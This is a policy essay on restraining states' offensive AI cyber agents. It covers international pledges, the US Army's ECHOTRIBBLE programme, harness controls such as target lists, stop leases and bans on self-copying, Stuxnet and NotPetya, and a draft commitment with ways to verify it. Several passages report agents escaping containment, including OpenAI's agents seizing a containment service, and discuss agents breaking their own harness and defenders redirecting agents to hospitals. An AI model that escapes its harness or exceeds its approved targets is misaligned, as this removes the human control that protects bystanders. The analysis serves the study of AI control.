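On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The United States and China did not sign. The 2018 Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace is a separate document that sets out general principles on malicious cyber activity. The 2026 text does not regulate states' offensive operations, though shared alerts could help if a government's agent escaped its limits and somebody reported it.

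On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). States have not yet decided what the framework would contain, including whether it would cover offensive operations.

A week later the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A duty of human oversight could in principle apply to the National Cyber Force's own agents, but Burnham's proposal does not commit Britain to that, and governments often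 exempt national security from their AI rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Of the three, the Manchester Compact seems the most promising place for a commitment on offensive agents, because Britain has already published principles for its cyber operations and is still drafting the compact. But the G20 includes Russia, China and the United States, and each would have to accept a limit on agencies whose work it barely acknowledges.

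### Proposals for restraint in offence

The most useful proposal on how states should conduct hacking is *Responsible Cyber Offense*, which Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work published on Lawfare in 2021. They accept that states will keep breaking into each other's systems and ask how a state can do so without needlessly harming everyone else.

Adams and colleagues start from two large espionage campaigns. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence hid a back door in a software update that went to about 18,000 organisations, but used it against only a small fraction of them. In the Microsoft Exchange campaign, hackers linked to China broke into tens of thousands of mail servers in early 2021 and left many of them with back doors that criminals could use. Both campaigns did damage, but Adams and colleagues consider the Exchange campaign much less responsible because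 it exposed bystanders who were of little use to the spies.

Their recommendations are technical. A state should test its tools before using them, avoid indiscriminate targeting, limit automation, and prevent criminals from taking over the access it creates. Most of these would be familiar to a penetration tester, and Aitel had founded a company that sold penetration-testing tools.

The argument for such rules is that a state can follow them without giving up spying or admitting to a particular operation. There are also good arguments against them. A standard for responsible hacking may make hacking look acceptable, and the organisations that had to rebuild their networks after SolarWinds are unlikely to have considered that operation restrained. The rules also favour states with skilled operators, because precise operations take more skill than careless ones.

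The advice on automation needs the most revision. In 2021 the main worry was malware that spread by itself, as NotPetya had in 2017. Such malware repeats a fixed procedure that its developers can test and give a stopping condition, whereas an AI agent has no fixed procedure to test. To limit an agent's automation, a state would have to limit what actions the agent may take and which targets it may act on, as well as how far it may spread.

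At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. This red line is clear, but it restricts the capabilities of AI systems rather than their use. Developers have probably crossed it already, since models can now complete attacks on whole simulated networks. It would also rule out the best testing agents, because an agent that can find a way into a bank with permission could also do so without it.

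Two American proposals from 2026 would instead change the definitions in Directive 3000.09. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software is a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that it is unclear which current category would cover agents that plan and carry out several steps, and asks the Pentagon to clarify this.

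Both proposals are mainly about drones, missiles and the systems that direct them. Their reasoning also applies to a cyber agent, which is software that selects targets and acts on them. But a better definition of an autonomous weapon would not affect cyber operations as long as the directive excludes them. Just Security also reports that after more than a decade of international talks on lethal autonomous weapons, states still disagree about what the term means. Negotiators on cyber agents could avoid some of that disagreement by limiting specific actions, such as deleting data without human approval, before trying to agree on a general definition of autonomy.

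### What no text yet covers

None of these public texts sets a maximum autonomy level for a state's offensive cyber agent or lists the actions that always need a human decision. None requires a state to enforce its target list outside the model, stop an agent within a stated time, or keep a record that anyone outside the government can check. None requires a state to tell a third party that its agent has entered the wrong network, or to disclose that it uses such agents at all.

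## Which rules survive without the target's consent

The case for using the testers' rules as a template for states rests on three premises:

1. The civilian controls really limit what agents do.
2. The controls that matter do not depend on the target's consent.
3. A state can impose them inside its own chain of command.

The premise about consent is the most doubtful, and most of the argument depends on it.

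ECHOTRIBBLE, a current US Army Cyber Command programme, is a good test case. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, describes command documents that plan for AI agents to find their way through an adversary's network and "neutralize" targets. A summary of Biddle's report, Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), adds that the agents would copy themselves from device to device, reach computers with no network connection, report back as little as possible and destroy themselves afterwards. The programme is at an early stage, and the command did not answer questions about safeguards.

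### Whether the controls limit agents

Most of the agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 had no harness checking their targets, so those incidents do not show that such checks fail. The incident with OpenAI's agents does give reason to doubt the checks, because those agents took administrator control of an internal service that was part of their containment. A harness is also software, so an agent that is good at breaking into software might be able to break into its own harness.

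The best answer is that some software is much harder to break into. A program that only checks an address against a list can be very small and can run on a separate machine that accepts nothing else from the agent. So the premise seems true of a well-built harness that the agent can't reach. A testing firm can usually set up such a harness, but a state may not be able to once its agent is running on the enemy's computers.

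### What the client contributes

The best defence of the consent premise is that the harness needs nothing from the target when it checks an action. It could compare addresses with a list equally well if spies had written it. Similarly, Adams and colleagues report that the SolarWinds operators disabled almost all of their back doors without using them, which required no victim's agreement.

Besides consenting to a penetration test, the client supplies facts, corrects mistakes and repairs damage. A state operating without the target's consent has to replace this help or do without it.

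| Control | What the client contributes | What happens without a client |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Makes the intrusion lawful | Fails, though an internal order can record limits |
| Target list | Supplies the list and corrects it | Carries over changed |
| Deny list | Names its fragile systems | Carries over almost whole |
| Action limits | Knows what it can restore | Carry over with stricter defaults |
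| Human checkpoints | Approves risky steps on its own systems | Carry over changed, but fail without contact |
| Stop control | Can phone the testers or use the switch | Carries over changed, but fails without contact |
| Log | Compares it with its own records | Carries over changed |
| Clean-up | Restores data and fixes the flaw | Mostly fails |

A general's signature can't replace the target's consent, but it can record limits. A state could adapt dos Santos's signed grant by giving the signing key to an office outside the hacking unit, and the harness would block any target the office had not approved. This would restrain the operators fairly well, but the office would work for the attacker, so nobody in the process would represent the target.

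The code that checks the target list needs no changes, but a state's list comes from intelligence. The online shop could find out in a few minutes who ran its help desk, whereas an intelligence officer can't call a foreign ministry to ask whether it still owns a server. If each of 50 entries has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. When it is unsure about a system, a tester's agent should ask, but a state's agent should leave the system alone. Entries also need an expiry date, since nobody will tell the state when an address changes hands.

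The list has to cover the machines an agent passes through as well as its final target. Adams and colleagues note that Russian state hackers have launched attacks from medical devices they had broken into, when something much less dangerous would have served. Bot Mutiny reports that Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, raised the same worry about ECHOTRIBBLE. He asked whether the agent would go through an American water utility, and take it down too, if an adversary had staged its own attacks from there. A strict list would forbid every intermediate machine that nobody had approved, but it would also make many operations impossible, so states will be tempted to list only the final target.

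A deny list requires less cooperation from the target, because a state can collect the addresses of hospitals, water utilities and emergency response teams from public sources. The state should not rely on official categories, though. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, points out that German law counts only some hospitals as critical infrastructure. A list copied from the law would leave smaller hospitals open to attack, but the state can add them itself. A deny list is harder to apply inside private networks, because different networks can use the same addresses.

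Action limits carry over well because they concern the attacker's own conduct. A harness can block deletions or password changes in an enemy's network as easily as in a client's. The state usually won't know whether the target has backups, so it should adopt the APAS default and treat every effect as irreversible unless it has evidence otherwise. It also can't rule out all disruption if the operation is meant to switch off a radar, so the limit would then have to forbid every effect except those the order specifies, on the machines it specifies.

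A ban on self-copying may be the most valuable of these limits. An Army presentation to vendors described an agent on a laptop that finds an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer on the same network and makes a copy of itself tailored to each. Nobody can test in advance a copy that an agent writes during an operation. Each copy also needs the same lists, a share of the same rate limit and a working stop control.

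Human checkpoints survive, but the approver knows less. The shop's manager knew that customer 90001 was fake, whereas an officer who approves a deletion on a foreign server sees mostly what the agent has found. The checkpoint will therefore prevent recklessness better than it prevents mistakes.

A state can log its agent's actions at least as well as a testing firm can, but it can't compare that log with the target's, as the client in a penetration test can.

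Apart from legal permission, the clean-up rule loses the most without the target's consent. An agent can and should remove its own tools and accounts, because criminals may find and use whatever it leaves behind. Interface treats such leftovers as a sign that a state has lost control of an operation. But the attacker can't replace a broken controller or restore a lost database, and an owner who doesn't know about the intrusion can't check that it has ended. Self-destruction, as planned for ECHOTRIBBLE, also removes the evidence that the owner would need for repairs. Unlike a testing firm, which reports the flaw so that the client can fix it, a spy agency generally prefers it to stay open.

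### An agent out of contact

APAS requires an agent to suspend its attack if the stop channel fails. States will find this hard to accept, because the networks they most want to enter are often cut off from the internet, and because every message the agent sends back could reveal it.

If some contact with the agent is possible, the state could give it a lease, a signed permission that expires unless somebody renews it. An agent with a one-hour lease that takes five actions a minute could take at most 300 more actions after its commanders decided to stop it. On an isolated network, nobody can renew the lease, so the only time limit left is a built-in expiry date. If that date were three days away, the same agent could take 21,600 actions that nobody could stop.

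A built-in limit also runs on the enemy's hardware. An agent on an isolated network has to bring its harness with it. The harness is still separate from the model, but the computer's owners can read or alter it, or set the computer's clock back.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores eleven past state operations from 0 to 1 on how well the state could override its own weapon. The highest score was 0.61, for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they call them illustrative. Three separate copies of a language model scored the same operations and gave lower overall ratings for human control.

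If an agent escapes for good, its owners may be able to do little about it. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) warns that rogue agents that can sustain themselves could be extremely hard to detect and counter, though it calls this risk more speculative than deliberate misuse.

A workable rule might lower the agent's autonomy level whenever contact fails. The agent could then carry out only a short, fixed series of steps that people had tested beforehand, and would otherwise shut down. This would remove much of the reason for using an AI agent on an isolated network, but people would still make the decisions that nobody could correct afterward.

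### A defender who misleads the agent

Defenders in a penetration test may set traps for the testers, but they work for the client, who doesn't want the agent to damage anything. A hostile defender might welcome it if the agent attacked a hospital and the agent's government got the blame.

The defender can redirect an agent to a computer it should not attack. Suppose an agent has orders to copy files from a ministry's server, `files.ministry.example`. The ministry controls the names on its own network, so it can point that name at a hospital's computer. A check on the name would then approve an attack on the hospital. Checking the address would help if the attacking state already had the right one, but it may have learned the address from the ministry's network. The defender can also leave documents that describe the hospital's computer as a secret military archive.

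A filter on the agent's outgoing traffic is less useful here too. Once the agent controls one of the ministry's machines, it can attack others from there, and the attacker's filter detects only the connection to the first machine. A client can put filters inside its own network to catch this, but a foreign ministry won't do so to help an attacker limit its agent.

The state could still adopt a rule that evidence from inside the target network may narrow the agent's permission but never widen it. A document describing a server as a military archive would not make it a target, while evidence that the server belongs to a hospital would stop the attack until a person had reviewed independent intelligence. Defenders could exploit this by planting false hospital evidence on every server they own. The attacker would lose some missions, but no patients would be hurt, so wrongly stopping an attack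 seems much better than wrongly attacking a hospital.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, built to sabotage centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. It used no AI, but its makers faced the problem of lost contact. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), the computer it had to reach was unlikely to have outbound internet access, so they built all the functions needed for the sabotage into the worm. They also built in several limits:

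- The sabotage code acted only on particular industrial controllers made by Siemens.
- A copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers.
- The worm copied itself to a drive only if the infection was less than 21 days old.
- It would not infect anything after 24 June 2012.

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, at more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. About 60% of the computers were in Iran, so about 40,000 were elsewhere. From recovered copies of the worm, Symantec traced 12,000 infections across 1,800 network domains back to ten first infections at five organisations. It concluded that the worm had escaped through the organisations' work with partners, and described the extra infections as "collateral damage".

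Stuxnet checked that it had reached its target before sabotaging anything, but not before spreading. Because of that check, most owners of infected computers had an infection to remove rather than a wrecked machine. APTS would require the check before every action, including each copy. Stuxnet already recorded the domain of each computer it infected, so it could have compared that domain with a list of approved organisations. A strict list would probably have prevented most of the spread. It might also have kept the worm from its target if the makers did not know which networks lay on the way. Symantec thought self-copying may have been necessary to find the right computer.

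The limit of three infections per drive applied to each drive separately, so it did not cap the total. If every infected computer passed the worm to one new drive, and every drive infected three computers, the tenth round alone would infect 3¹⁰, or 59,049, computers. Capping the total would require one count shared by all the copies, which is impossible without contact. A shorter deadline would have been easier. The version built on 1 March 2010, which caused 69% of the infections that Symantec traced, could keep spreading for more than two years, while testing firms often work in windows of a few weeks.

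Each copy of Stuxnet also contained a log of the computers infected before it, which let Symantec find the first victims. An agency that learned from this would keep its records on its own systems, so an agent out of contact would have no log that anyone could review.

### NotPetya

Russian military intelligence released NotPetya on 27 June 2017 through a back door in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used for tax reports. The malware spread by itself into multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It looked like ransomware, but the attackers had not kept track of the codes needed to unlock the victims' data.

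The usual estimate of the damage is $10 billion. In a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, cyber insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer could trace only about $4.9 billion to named victims, including up to $560 million in Ukraine. But his figure leaves out most of the harm to the victims' customers. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) conservatively estimates that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the losses reported by the companies hit directly. Together, the two figures come to roughly $12 billion. The studies use different methods, but $10 billion seems about right.

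Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That figure presumably counts infected machines, since Ukraine's $560 million in losses is less than 6% of the $10 billion total.

A target check each time NotPetya copied itself could have kept it out of most of the multinationals' networks abroad. The check would have had to recognise the companies themselves, because their offices in Kyiv and Copenhagen shared internal networks and a list of Ukrainian internet addresses would not have distinguished between those offices. No target check would have protected the customers of a company on the target list.

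An action limit might have helped even more. If the attackers had allowed only reversible effects and kept the unlocking codes, they could have released the codes once the worm spread out of control. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days. With a code, it could have recovered much of its data sooner, but it would still have had to clean its network and would have had good reason to distrust anything its attacker sent.

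A stop control would probably have done less. Nayak and colleagues say that NotPetya had no way to abort, and they regard weak override as the main failing in all eleven operations. But they score NotPetya lower for predictability (0.15) than for override (0.29), which suggests that the trouble began before anyone could have needed to stop it. A human checkpoint before the release would not have changed the outcome if the person on duty wanted the attack to go ahead.

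Johansmeyer draws the opposite lesson, that governments worry too much about spillover. The world economy absorbed the loss easily, and Russia's own losses, perhaps $245 million, were too small to change its plans. This is a fair point about the attacker's interests, and it means that fear of self-harm won't do much to make states careful. The argument is weaker on what states owe to bystanders such as Merck, a drug company that had no part in the war but could not supply some vaccines.

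### Rules inside a chain of command

States have some advantages over testing firms in imposing rules. An army can test a harness, order its units to use it, and punish officers who bypass it. It can do this without building the model, because whoever runs the operation controls the harness. Governments also have a legal reason to impose rules, since international law attributes the acts of a state's own forces to the state. As Nayak and colleagues argue, this holds whether a person or a machine carried out the act.

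In a state cyber operation, the unit that wants the mission to succeed would also check the targets, approve the risky steps and review the log. In a penetration test, the client has a separate interest in all three. A state would have to create that separation, for instance by giving target approval and log review to different offices. Otherwise the unit would drop the controls once they got in the way of an important mission.

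DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* quotes Christopher Eubank, the general in charge of Army Cyber Command, as saying that humans are responsible for all risk and that no agent has been allowed to assume it. Eubank was discussing agents that defend the Pentagon's own network. According to Bot Mutiny, the same command's documents on ECHOTRIBBLE say the software "must operate with minimal human oversight". The first statement describes current practice and the second a plan, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a command's willingness to control its agents matters more than its ability to do so.

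States have the least control over people outside the uniformed forces. Interface describes governments that leave operations to companies, criminals or universities with little supervision. A state could write the harness into a contractor's terms, much as a client does with a testing firm, but it can hardly do so for criminals when it denies any connection to them. Even when an agency runs the operation itself, outsiders may never learn whether the rules worked. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a state can keep full internal records of who authorised an operation without showing them to its own legislature.

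### Military targeting as the better model

There is a strong case for replacing penetration testing with military targeting as the model, because armies have always attacked people who do not consent. American targeting staff build target lists from intelligence, keep a list of places that nobody may strike, estimate the harm to civilians, consult lawyers and assess the damage afterwards. This procedure therefore assigns someone to most of the jobs that a client would do in a penetration test. Officers also already know and respect it, unlike a voluntary standard from a software foundation.

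The usual reply is that these procedures were not written for a weapon that chooses its own steps. Targeting staff approve a particular target and a weapon whose effects they have studied, but an AI agent may choose its route and methods hours after the approval. Nayak and colleagues argue that the *Tallinn Manual* assumes that a person made each targeting decision. *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of the US Department of Defense's law of war manual, states that it is not well settled exactly how the law of war applies to cyber operations. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, writing from the Army's cyber institute at West Point, say that the technology has outpaced the means of using it responsibly, and call the result a "control deficit".

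Commanders have long sent out patrols that choose their own route. Nayak and colleagues cite Merel Ekelhof's work on targeting, which found that human control is spread over the whole targeting process and does not sit only with whoever pulls the trigger. On that view, an agent could choose some of its own steps and remain under control. But a patrol leader who comes across a hospital understands what it is and can call off the attack. Bot Mutiny, drawing on Biddle's report, quotes William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, who thinks that current AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognize when an action is a bad idea.

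The guidance is also in the wrong form for a harness. Interface counts roughly 300 pages of doctrine that an American air force planner might need for a NATO cyber operation. A trained officer can use judgment to apply them, but a harness needs specified addresses, permitted actions and times.

The two models are therefore more useful together than as alternatives. Targeting staff can decide what belongs on the target and deny lists and how much harm is acceptable, and a harness can enforce those decisions at every step. If the agent found a new server, the harness would block access to it until the staff had assessed it as a new target. This would slow operations, especially where contact with the agent is poor, but it would keep approval for one machine from extending to everything the agent could reach from there.

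The combination fits wartime operations best. Much state hacking is peacetime spying by agencies that do not follow military targeting procedure. A template for those agencies would have to specify who does the work of the targeting staff.

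## A possible state commitment and how it could be checked

A state can impose most of these rules on its own agents, but an internal order does not reassure other governments. The rules could serve as a commitment between states only if states have reasons to accept them and can tell whether others follow them.

### A draft in eight clauses

The draft commitment below is illustrative. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are guesses at what an agency might tolerate. It covers any AI agent that a state runs, pays for or directs in another party's systems without that party's consent.

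1. A named official outside the unit that runs the operation approves it in writing, including the effects it may have.
2. The agent acts only on systems listed in the approval, including those it passes through, and a harness outside the model enforces the list.
3. The agent never acts on hospitals, emergency response teams or systems used to command nuclear weapons.
4. The approval lasts at most 30 days, and the agent shuts down unless the official renews it.
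5. The agent does not copy itself to another machine unless a person has approved that machine.
6. A person approves each action that would delete data, alter data or disable a system.
7. The state can stop the agent and all its copies within ten minutes whenever it has contact with them, and tests this before each operation.
8. The state keeps complete logs for ten years, where the unit that runs the operation can't change them.

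| Clause | Example of a breach | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Named approver | A unit commander starts an operation alone | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it |
| Target list | The agent moves from a listed ministry to an unlisted supplier | The intrusion, but not the list |
| Deny list | The agent locks a hospital's patient records | The effect, and sometimes who caused it |
| Time limit | The agent keeps working for three months on one approval | Long activity, but not whether anyone renewed the approval |
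| Spreading | Copies turn up on machines that nobody approved | The copies, especially in unrelated organisations |
| Human approval | The agent wipes a database by itself | The empty database, but not who decided |
| Stop control | The state skips the test | Nothing |
| Logs | An agency deletes a log after an embarrassing accident | Nothing, unless it had deposited a hash of the log |

Nuclear command is the hardest entry on the deny list to specify, because no nuclear power will publish a list of the computers that carry its launch orders. Other states would have to rely on intelligence, and leave a military network alone when they were unsure what it carried.

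### Effects that others can see

The bans on touching hospitals and on unsupervised spreading are the easiest to check, because a breach leaves evidence on computers that the attacker doesn't own. The requirement for human approval before destructive effects is harder to check. A ministry can see that its database is gone, but not whether an officer approved the deletion, which the draft would permit. A flat ban on deleting civilian data would be much easier to check, but governments would be much less willing to sign it.

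Speed and scale can suggest that software was making the decisions. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that human piloting is an unlikely explanation for a drone's very fast reaction, or for hundreds of drones adapting together to events. Investigators could look for similar signs in a network, such as five actions a minute for two days without a break, each adapted to the result of the one before. But an ordinary script can be just as fast, and an agent can slow down on purpose. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* proposes decoy systems that attract AI attackers and record how they work. Even a perfect decoy would show only that an agent was present, which the draft allows.

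Recovered software is better evidence. Symantec, for example, worked out Stuxnet's built-in limits from copies of the worm. An agent that works over the internet can keep its model and harness on the attacker's servers, so the victim sees only commands. Agents on isolated networks are the hardest to control, but they carry their harness with them, so they may leave the most to examine. This would not hold if they destroy themselves, as the US Army plans for ECHOTRIBBLE to do.

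Investigators also have to establish whose agent it was. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) points out that governments use proxies and false flags to hide their part in an attack. With agents, investigators must also determine whether someone ordered the harmful behaviour, the agent did it unexpectedly, or an outsider hijacked the agent. This second question matters less under the draft, because its bans do not depend on intent. A state breaks its promise if its agent locks a hospital's records, whatever its officers intended.

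Even clear proof of a violation may not have consequences. CIPS's *The Weaponization of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* (2025) notes that no real mechanism enforces the UN's cyber norms, and the draft commitment would not create one. It would only give other governments something more specific to complain about.

### Procedures that others cannot see

Sceptics have long argued that nobody could verify limits on cyber weapons. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with Cyber Arms Control* predicted in 2010 that verifying such limits would make verifying the Biological Weapons Convention seem simple. States never agreed on a verification protocol for that treaty, because the technology has civilian uses and is easy to hide.

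*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that older treaties relied on physical measurement, for which AI has no equivalent. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They could measure a difference because the two missiles had different warheads. By contrast, an AI agent with a target list may send exactly the same traffic as one without.

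States do sign agreements that nobody can verify. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the regulated weapons had no oversight. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states have notoriously violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacks formal verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention does let members demand an inspection of a suspected violator, but no such inspection has ever taken place.

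Work on armed drones offers a partial solution. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, looked for ways to check a ban on autonomous weapons. The trouble is that the same drone can attack with or without a human decision, depending on its software. Armed forces would not let foreigners inspect that software, and could replace it after an inspection anyway. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, therefore proposes checking each attack afterwards:

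1. The state records what the operator saw, which commands the operator gave, and who the operator and commander were.
2. It computes a hash of the record, which an international organisation collects together with the time. The organisation can't reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. Months later, when the record no longer affects the fighting, the organisation picks attacks at random or responds to a challenge, and asks for the originals.
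4. It recomputes the hash to check that the state hasn't changed the record in the meantime.

A state could seal the log of each cyber operation in this way, along with the signed approval, the target list and the result of the stop test. Suppose it seals the records of 100 operations, five of which broke the rules, and the organisation opens ten sets of records at random. The organisation has about a 42% chance of opening at least one of the five, which is a fairly good deterrent for ten inspections.

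But the organisation cannot randomly select an operation whose record the state never sealed. In Altmann's scheme, the drone keeps a second record, and people generally notice a missile strike. In a cyber operation, the only independent record is the victim's log. A victim that found an intruder could challenge the state it suspected, which would have to produce a matching record or deny the operation. A state willing to lie would deny it, but would then risk exposure by a leak or a rival's intelligence service.

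Secrets also last longer in cyber operations. Altmann expects the organisation to wait months, but probably not much longer than a year, before asking for a record. A cyber log may describe a software flaw or a way into a network that the state is still using five years later. The state could reduce this problem by sealing the approval separately from the technical log and opening only the approval. Inspectors would then learn that a named official had signed the approval, but not whether the agent had stayed within its terms.

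Altmann thinks states could start without a treaty by letting a trusted intermediary hold the hashes. A neutral government might fill that role for two rival powers. This arrangement would still leave a gap for agents that are out of contact. Altmann suggests that drones that destroy themselves in an attack send the data to the control station beforehand, but an agent on an isolated network can't send anything.

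### Oversight at home

A legislature can demand records that foreign governments will not see. Section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". This is an operation by the armed forces against a country or foreign terrorist group, outside publicly acknowledged hostilities, that meets at least one of several tests, such as a medium or high estimate of collateral effects or a medium or high probability of political retaliation. Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours of the use of a cyber weapon, plus quarterly results of legal reviews. The Code also provides for quarterly briefings on military operations in cyberspace, including clandestine ones.

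None of these provisions requires the Pentagon to tell Congress how much an agent decided by itself. Congress could also require it to report the agent's autonomy level, the date of the last stop test and the number of actions the harness blocked. This is probably the easiest improvement available, because it requires no negotiation with other countries.

However, the notices arrive after the operation, too late to stop the agent. The department that runs an operation also makes the estimates that help determine whether Congress is told about it, and those estimates are harder to make when the agent picks its own route. Both notice requirements exempt covert action, which the government reports to Congress under separate rules.

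The American text closest to the draft is the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which in August 2026 set up a programme for vetted companies to hack foreign criminal groups under government direction. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, oversee the programme and must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force. A company that discovers it has gone beyond its approval must stop and report this immediately. The departments can require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

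CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* finds that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds. The memorandum also sets no limit on how much of the work AI agents may do. But it is good evidence that a government keen on offensive operations will accept a named approver and a duty to stop.

### Contact points and accident reports

A state that finds an agent in its power grid may need to reach the agent's owner within minutes. More than a hundred states have listed contacts in a UN directory that opened in 2024, and the United States and Russia set up a channel for cyber incidents in 2013.

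Unlike the trusted agents in a red-team test, a government that gets a call about its spying operation will deny it or say nothing. It could still stop the AI agent without admitting anything, and the caller would see the activity end.

The official who answers may also not know the truth. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) point out that confidence-building measures, such as these contact points, assume that actions come from human intent. An official could honestly reply that nobody had ordered an attack on the power grid and still be wrong about whose agent was there. The official would have to check the agents' logs before answering, so a contact point needs someone on duty who can read them.

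The draft does not require states to report accidents, because a report would reveal the operation and agencies would probably reject the whole commitment over that requirement. The American contractor programme does require reports, but companies make them to the US government, and its examples of unintended targets are all American people or computers. A foreign hospital might never learn that an agent had been in its network.

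An anonymous warning would be easier to accept. The state could send the hospital's national response team a list of the affected machines, what the agent changed and how to remove it. This would help the hospital a good deal, though outsiders could not check whether states always sent the warning.

Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed on a convention that requires a government to warn others of a nuclear accident whose fallout could reach them. Governments knew that hiding such an accident would probably fail, because fallout sets off detectors abroad, as it had in Sweden. A government might more easily hide an AI agent's mistake, because an agent that quietly copies files from the wrong hospital may never set off an alarm.

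### What a state would give up and gain

Intelligence agencies would worry most about secrecy. Any approval or log could leak, and having an outside office check targets means more people know about the operation. The commitment would also make operations harder to deny, since a government can hardly claim to know nothing about an operation whose log it has sealed.

Commanders would probably object that human approval is too slow. Just Security reports that the United States, in its latest cyber strategy, promises to adopt AI agents rapidly for "network defense and disruption". China has reasons to hurry too. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about thirty targets and automated 80 to 90% of the work.

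The argument from speed is strong for defence. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of an electricity grid that has to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve, to stop a failure from spreading. Baldoni would let defenders take limited kinds of action like this without asking, but would require government authorisation to enter an adversary's or another country's systems. That distinction seems right. An offensive operation often takes weeks to prepare, so waiting an hour for someone to approve a deletion rarely ruins it. The Chinese group left 10 to 20% of the work to people and still attacked thirty targets, which suggests that a few human decisions do not slow an operation much.

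A state could also evade the rules by letting others do the hacking. Private companies own many of the tools, as Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* points out, so limits on states alone would leave many of those tools uncovered. The draft covers companies that a state pays or directs, and the American programme suggests that a government can impose such terms. But the draft does not cover criminals whom a state merely tolerates, and a government that wanted to cheat would probably use them. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Additional Note to the Norm Against Offensive Cyber Operations by Non-state Actors* warns that some governments can't control private hacking and others choose to ignore it.

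Most of these objections rest on the fear that a state that breaks the rules will gain an advantage over one that keeps them. According to Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control (Apropos of the New York Times Editorial)*, opponents believe that adversaries will attack no matter what the United States does, and that one-sided restraint is therefore foolish.

This is a good argument against giving up offensive operations, but a weaker one against most of the draft, because an agency benefits from controlling its agents even if no one else controls theirs. An agent that strays into a supplier's network may alert the defenders and waste months of preparation. A commander whose agent behaved as Mythos 5 did at AISI would want a working stop control whether or not Russia had signed the commitment.

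Self-interest explains why a state might adopt the controls, but the main reason to announce them is the risk of escalation by mistake. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) describes a military domain in which misperceptions could lead to a conflict that nobody intended. For example, an agent sent to copy files from a defence ministry might use a shared password to enter an early-warning network. If this happened during a crisis, the other side would find an intruder among its nuclear systems and have to guess whether an attack was coming. A public promise to stay out of such systems would make it somewhat easier to believe that the intrusion was accidental.

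Nuclear powers have made promises of this kind without any way to check them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although neither country can inspect the other's command system.

### The anti-satellite pledge

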